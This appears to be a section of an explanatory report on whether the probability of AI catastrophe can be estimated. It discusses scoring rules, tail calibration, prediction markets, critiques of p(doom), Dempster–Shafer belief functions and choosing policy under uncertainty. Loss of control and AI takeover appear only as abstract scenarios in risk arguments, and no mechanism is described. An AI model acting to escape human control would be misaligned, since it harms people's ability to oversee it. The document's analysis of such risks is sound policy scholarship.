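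Alexander also doubts that AI can forecast AI progress. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts told Alexander that they saw no special problem with AI questions. If there is a problem, AIRO's models may put the arrival of dangerous capabilities too late, which would make their probability for 2030 too low. This would still leave open whether such capabilities are likely to cause a catastrophe once they exist.

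### How little the tail affects a score

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000. The expected loss in logarithmic score, compared with giving the true probability, is

0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.9999) ≈ 0.0014.

Scores based on natural logarithms are measured in nats. Under the Brier score, confusing a 0.1% chance of disaster with a 0.01% chance adds an expected loss of (0.001 − 0.0001)², or 0.00000081. Giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 70% adds 0.01. A forecaster could make the tenfold error about disasters more than 12,000 times before the total loss matched that of the one ordinary error.

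The less accurate forecaster may even appear better. If the correct probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance of no disaster across 1,000 independent questions of this kind. The forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 would then score better under either rule than one who said 1 in 1,000.

To rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 per question with 95% confidence, we need about 3,000 questions without a disaster. If the risk were that high, the chance of seeing no disasters in n questions would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. Even if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, there is a 26% chance that at least one disaster happens during those 3,000 questions and prevents us from ruling out the higher figure.

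AIRO's weekly runs can't supply these questions, because they cover the same few events each time. Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose someone trusts the models' 6% and the experts' 2% equally. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2050, their trust in the experts' forecast should rise only from 50% to 51%.

Developers who adjust a forecasting system to improve its ordinary scores can make its small probabilities less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, recommends capping forecasts so they don't get too close to 0% or 100%. On everyday questions, a minimum of 1% protects against overconfidence with little effect on the score. When the true chance is one in a million, the same minimum worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0001 but overstates the risk by a factor of 10,000.

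The review also recommends Platt scaling, which uses past results to fit a correction to the logarithm of the odds. In one test it improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A correction that multiplies the log-odds by 1.2 would move a forecast of 70% to 73%, a small change that a few hundred ordinary results might justify. The same correction would move 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000, although those results may include no events that rare. AIRO shows no sign of using either adjustment, but a system that does could improve its ranking while its estimates of catastrophe got worse.

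### Tail calibration

The problem is more serious for a full distribution than for a single probability. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. This holds even for strictly proper rules, under which the true distribution always has the best expected score.

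For example, a forecaster could replace a correct bell curve with a mixture that puts one millionth of its weight on a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The two forecasts would score almost identically, but the mixture makes an outcome more than 10 standard deviations above the mean over ten trillion times as likely.

Allen and colleagues therefore propose checking the tail directly. Their case study uses rainfall forecasts, which suit the method because there are so many of them. The analyst picks a high threshold and makes two comparisons:

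- **Occurrence.** The share of days with rain above the threshold should match the average forecast probability of rain above it. If that probability is 0.1%, about 10 days in 10,000 should pass the threshold.
- **Severity.** On the days that pass, the amount above the threshold should vary as the forecasts said it would. About half of these days should be above the forecast's median for such days, and about a tenth above its 90th percentile.

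The forecast is tail calibrated if both comparisons come closer and closer to a perfect match as the threshold rises toward the largest possible value. In symbols, if Y is the outcome and F(t) is the forecast probability that it is no higher than t, the condition for occurrence is

P(Y > t) ÷ average of (1 − F(t)) → 1.

A forecast can pass one check and fail the other. If a forecaster gives every amount above some level one-tenth of the correct probability, the forecast passes the severity check, but extreme days happen ten times as often as predicted. A forecaster who can't tell which days will be stormy may predict the right number of extreme days overall but badly underestimate how extreme they are. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee that a forecast passes either check.

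AIRO's questions about total harm use several thresholds, so in principle analysts can check both occurrence and severity. They could start with small incidents, which are common enough to count. But the definition concerns what happens as the threshold rises, and there are far too few AI incidents with 100,000 deaths to show whether forecasts that match outcomes for small incidents still match at that level. The question about a global catastrophe has a yes-or-no answer, so analysts can check only occurrence, and they would need thousands of independent cases, which we don't have.

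### A million resolved questions

Prediction markets do have thousands of resolved questions. In October 2026, the journal PNAS published a study by a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University. It covered 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. *The knowability of the future*, the study's preprint, describes questions in twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

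In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok commented that you "can't beat that". But calibration is only part of accuracy, as the study's results on timing show. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a question's lifetime. They became more accurate later mainly because people got better at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

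The study also found that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. These biases can cancel out in an average. Suppose the platforms give a 20% probability to each of 1,000 conflict questions and 1,000 election questions, and the events happen 15% of the time in the first group and 25% in the second. Across all 2,000 questions, 20% of the events happen, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

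The bias on technology might suggest lowering forecasts of AI catastrophe, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so AI may need a different correction from technology in general. Neither bias provides much evidence about an event that has never happened. A million questions are easily enough to test forecasts of 1 in 1,000 for ordinary events, if analysts examine the smallest probabilities separately. The result would apply to AI catastrophe only if forecasters make the same kinds of error about both kinds of event.

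Prediction markets are most useful for questions about risk that resolve soon. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* singles out questions such as whether the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. Even over short periods, prices for rare disasters can be unstable. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, a Polymarket market gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year, and the price later fell to 5%.

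Traders have little reason to correct a market price that overstates the chance of a distant catastrophe. Suppose a market priced a catastrophe by 2050 at 1%, and a trader was sure the true chance was 0.1%. The trader could put up 99 cents to win 1 cent, a return of about 1% over 24 years. A savings account would almost certainly pay more, so the price could stay at ten times the true probability even if every trader knew it was wrong.

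## Proposals to replace or discount the probability of AI catastrophe

Scores and market prices can't yet show whether a probability of AI catastrophe is right. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds, though insiders usually state theirs as a p(doom). Two computer scientists at Princeton University want governments to disregard such numbers when making policy. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would keep asking for them, but would also ask how much evidence there is on each side.

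### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts the release of AI models therefore owes people an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster who supplied the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a skeptic.

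One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, so a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

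Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Estimates based on the brain's computation rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

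Even a lot of data may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extended a curve fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause human extinction within 50 years. The death tolls in the data spanned about three powers of ten and the extension covered seven more, so a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

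The remaining way to estimate the probability is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the written explanations rarely used quantitative models. A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. We would not believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year, even if they had called many elections correctly.

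Narayanan and Kapoor add a thought experiment about rare events. Two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, and all probabilities from 0% to 100% are equally common. One always reports the true probability, while the other never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the truthful forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

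Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and luck on the other questions affects both scores equally. Roughly 100,000 questions are then enough to tell them apart under either rule. It is therefore possible to detect overestimates of small probabilities for ordinary events, though not for extinction.

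Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up, because logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates would therefore report a number near the top of that range.

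The argument about scoring is weak. Suppose a forecaster considers probabilities of 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 equally plausible. The logarithmic score rewards reporting the mean, 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. But the mean is the forecaster's actual probability, so the score doesn't inflate the forecast.

### What governments would do without the number

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they opposed restrictions on AI development. They also accepted forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and effects on jobs, because a forecaster's record on those questions is informative. But such forecasts are useful only if the milestones are meaningful. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question required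 only good performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this advice in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Most of their measures are "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and stronger defenses against cyberattacks.

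The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets a higher bar for restrictions that respond to anticipated harm, burden companies that did not cause the harm, or bypass the normal process of lawmaking. It argues that restricting access to powerful AI gains a few months at most, because publicly available models soon catch up, and that society should use any such delay to prepare. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, protects against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

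In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI's potential more seriously than the word "normal" might suggest. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to test whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of its effects. They call resilience the most neglected defense and say it "must become central".

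### The number that remains

Critics reply that a government can't avoid estimating the risk. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is implicitly treating the chance of that catastrophe as below 0.1%. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, makes a similar point about Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI would probably increase the existential risk, which invites the question "by how much?"

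Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may refuse to restrict people's freedom on principle, without calculating anything. But this answer doesn't cover their recommendation in *AI as Normal Technology* to promote open AI models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Although they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, the trade-off makes sense only to someone who thinks that losing control of a superintelligent AI is fairly unlikely.

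Uncertainty about AI also undermines confidence that it is safe or that restricting it would do harm. One reader of the 2024 essay asked what justified its confidence that restrictions would backfire if nobody can forecast the risk. Alexander had already named a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to Tyler Cowen: concluding from great uncertainty that everything will be fine. Alexander put the existential risk from AI at 33%, but said that the argument would still be bad if AI proved entirely harmless.

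It is equally wrong to conclude from great uncertainty that the risk must be high. titotal calls this "humility bias" and gives the example of a man who knows nothing about volcanoes. Asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years, he says 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident. His answer is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

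Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, also argues that giving numbers makes people accountable for their forecasts. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators wrote that it wouldn't, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion. Readers could see afterwards who had been closer. That question resolved within three months, however, so the example supports forecasting the early signs of an AI catastrophe more than forecasting the catastrophe itself.

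Numbers also make inconsistent beliefs easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines a skeptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The skeptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. But those two figures imply a risk today of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the skeptic stated. Nobody could have found this mistake if the skeptic had said only "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried".

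### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability combines several questions that officials should ask separately. He illustrates them with a six-sided die on which one face has a star, two are blank, and three have not been seen.

- **How strong is the evidence that you will roll a star?** You know of one star among the six faces, so the answer is 1/6. This is the Belief in a star.
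- **How far does the evidence leave a star possible?** Only two faces are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is the Plausibility of a star.
- **How likely is a star?** One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so you might say 1/3.

Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals C, and Plausibility equals C + I, or 1 − N. When there is no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability.

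The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. It was designed for evidence that bears on a question only indirectly. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. Her statement supports his guilt to degree 0.8. The remaining 0.2 represents ignorance rather than support for his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her statement isn't evidence either way.

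Lohn considers probability better suited to randomness than to ignorance, and most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance. However, an example from *AI as Normal Technology* shows that ignorance alone doesn't make a probability useless. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from errors in measurement, not randomness, and more measurements resolved it. The estimate was sound because the astronomers had a good model of orbits, whereas AI forecasters have no comparably good model of their subject.

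Separating evidence from ignorance could still clarify some disagreements. Lohn takes the two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute had brought together to argue about AI, using estimates of 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned. The probabilities are 250 times apart, yet these triplets would produce them:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
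|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.9985 |

Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their arguments point to different Beliefs. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

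### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. An analyst who wants to combine their estimates must first decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80] if they represent ignorance, and [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0] otherwise.

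The analyst then multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. When one expert supports catastrophe and the other is ignorant, the product counts toward catastrophe, because ignorance contradicts nothing. If the remainders are ignorance, the combined Belief is

0.15 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.32.

The other 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80) is ignorance. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 1.

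If both experts assign their remaining weight to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 (0.15 × 0.20), agree on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80), and conflict with a weight of 0.29 (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20). Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so the Belief stays at 0.03 and the Plausibility rises to 0.32.

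Lohn also tries a compromise in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
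| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, and adding experts widens the range. If ten experts each say 15%, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 80% when the other 85% is treated as ignorance, but about 3 in 100 million when it is treated as belief that no catastrophe will occur.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of people who read the same research on AI. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. With two experts, this method takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplet and rescales the results. It gives the 30%-reliable experts a combined Belief of 0.052, between their individual values of 0.045 and 0.06. Pooling ten experts with identical triplets would leave the triplet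 unchanged.

Even for independent experts, the answer of 0.042 depends on an unstated assumption about the probability they started from. When no belief is assigned to ignorance, Dempster's rule matches Bayes' rule for people who began at 50%. An expert who moved from 50% to 15% must have found evidence against catastrophe, so combining two such experts lowers the probability further. But if both began at 1%, the first expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 17.5 and the second's by 24.8. Applying both to the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started can't tell whether to report 4% or 81%.

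Dempster's rule can also turn a tiny overlap into certainty. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes and cites a 1986 paper on them by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. For example, one expert might be 99% certain that AI will be harmless and 1% certain that it will take over, while another is 99% certain that criminals will use AI to cause a disaster and 1% certain that it will take over. Takeover is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule rescales its Belief to 1. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.0001 and counts nearly everything else as ignorance, which seems far more sensible.

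### Turning a triplet into a probability

Lohn calculates a probability from a triplet as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out ignorance (I). The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 25%. Another natural method, splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes (C + I ÷ 2), gives 49.9% for the same triplet.

An even split and Lohn's formula are both versions of C + qI, where q is the share of ignorance assigned to catastrophe. An even split sets q at 0.5. Lohn's formula sets q at C ÷ (C + N), which means assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the available evidence. That assumption seems reasonable for a die with three of its six faces visible, but it is hard to defend when the available evidence is 0.4% of the total.

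The formula fails in extreme cases. If there is even slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], it gives a probability of 100%. Under complete ignorance, it is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero.

The answer from an even split depends on how many outcomes the analyst lists. If the outcomes are no catastrophe, a catastrophe with survivors, and extinction, an analyst who knows nothing about their likelihood assigns two-thirds to some kind of catastrophe. An even split also builds in the humility bias that titotal describes. Setting q at 1%, perhaps because most technologies don't cause catastrophes, turns 25% or 49.9% into 1.1%.

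The choice of method also changes how much the skeptics and the concerned appear to disagree. With an even split, their triplets give probabilities of 25% and 50%, which reduces a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one.

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, although some people treat them that way. Lohn cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the approach. A well-known puzzle shows the problem. A governor chooses one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random for a pardon. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will not be pardoned. If A is the one pardoned, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how he would choose.

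The guard names B. Depending on how he chooses whom to name, A's chance of a pardon is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2. But Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, as if no ignorance remained. It would give the same result if the guard named C, so A's Belief would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he heard. A consistent forecaster can't expect, before hearing an answer, that it will make them more confident.

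Pearl praised belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Lohn's most practical recommendation uses them this way. Officials would still ask for the probability of a catastrophe, but they would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for it and against it. They could do this without choosing a combination rule.

The experts' answers would still be guesses. Lohn concedes that their Beliefs may be less accurate than their probabilities, because they have had more practice with probabilities, but an analyst may find it easier to judge an expert's reliability than the expert's claim. He says his main aim is clearer communication, not accuracy. His approach could make experts less accountable, since one who always gives a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 can never be wrong.

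### Choosing with a range

Another alternative, which philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probability, keeps the ordinary rules of probability but allows a person to hold a set of probabilities for an event instead of just one. An official might accept every value from 0.1% to 10% for the chance of an AI catastrophe and decline to choose among them.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the government must choose one of three policies. Doing nothing has no direct cost. A resilience program costs $5 billion, saves $6 billion by stopping ordinary cyberattacks, and reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 20%. Restricting AI development costs $200 billion in lost benefits and reduces the expected loss by 80%. The table shows the total expected cost of each policy, in billions of dollars, for three values in the range.

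| | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Resilience program | 7 | 79 | 799 |
| Restrict AI development | 202 | 220 | 400 |

The resilience program costs less than doing nothing at every probability, so the official can reject doing nothing without choosing a probability. This is the appeal of the "no regret" policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But whether to restrict AI still depends on the probability, since restriction is better than resilience above 3.35% and worse below it.

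The maximin rule chooses between the two by picking the policy with the best worst case. At 10%, the top of the range, restriction costs $400 billion and resilience $799 billion, so maximin favors restriction. If the range ended at 1%, it would favor resilience. An article in Lawfare reports a widely held view among scholars of regulation that maximin can justify precaution when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Without some minimum probability, the rule would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster. But deciding what counts as nontrivial requires the kind of estimate that the rule was meant to avoid.

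Analysts who use robust decision-making start instead with a policy, simulate it in many possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they try to repair the policy or find one that does acceptably well in more of those futures. In the table, resilience fails when the probability is above 3.35%. The official could begin with resilience, decide in advance which warning signs would suggest a higher risk, and prepare restrictions to introduce if those signs appear. This plan works only if the signs appear early enough.

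This method can also show that the probability isn't the main source of disagreement. If restrictions reduced the expected loss by only 20%, they would be worse than resilience at every probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could even increase the risk, so for them the effect of the policy matters more than p(doom).

A reader of their 2024 essay pointed out that the starting risk is also hard to define. Forecasters calculate the odds of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody deflects the asteroid. AI has no similar baseline without safety work, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary development. Two people may therefore give different probabilities because they assume different amounts of safety work.

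A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* suggested that officials don't need to know the starting risk, since they would want to halve it whatever it was. Officials can rank measures that cost the same this way, but they need the starting risk to decide how much to spend. Halving a 10% chance of a $10 trillion loss is worth $500 billion, while halving a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss is worth $5 million.

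Supporters of a single probability, often called Bayesians, argue that anyone choosing between resilience and restriction acts as if the probability were above or below 3.35%. A range also lets officials use different values for different decisions. Suppose one department uses 10% and pays $900 million for a project that removes a thousandth of the risk, while another uses 0.1% and refuses to pay $20 million for a project that removes just as much. Whatever the true probability is, the government could have bought the same protection for $880 million less. Using the same probability in both departments would have prevented this waste, even if that probability was inaccurate.

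A single probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) compares it to answering "no" to two questions: whether vaccines cause autism, and whether drinking monkey blood does. Both answers are right, but dozens of studies support the first and only common sense supports the second. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. A Bayesian therefore has no reason to object to Lohn's two extra questions.

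Alexander also argues that a company would make better decisions using a top forecasting team's numbers than using random ones. This is convincing for questions on which such teams have a record, such as whether Congress will impeach a president. For AI catastrophe, a government that always uses the same probability can make consistent choices that are still wrong. If the true chance is 0.1% and the government uses 10%, it will choose restriction and pay $195 billion more than it needed to. If the true chance is 10% and it uses 0.1%, it will choose resilience, and its mistake will cost $399 billion.
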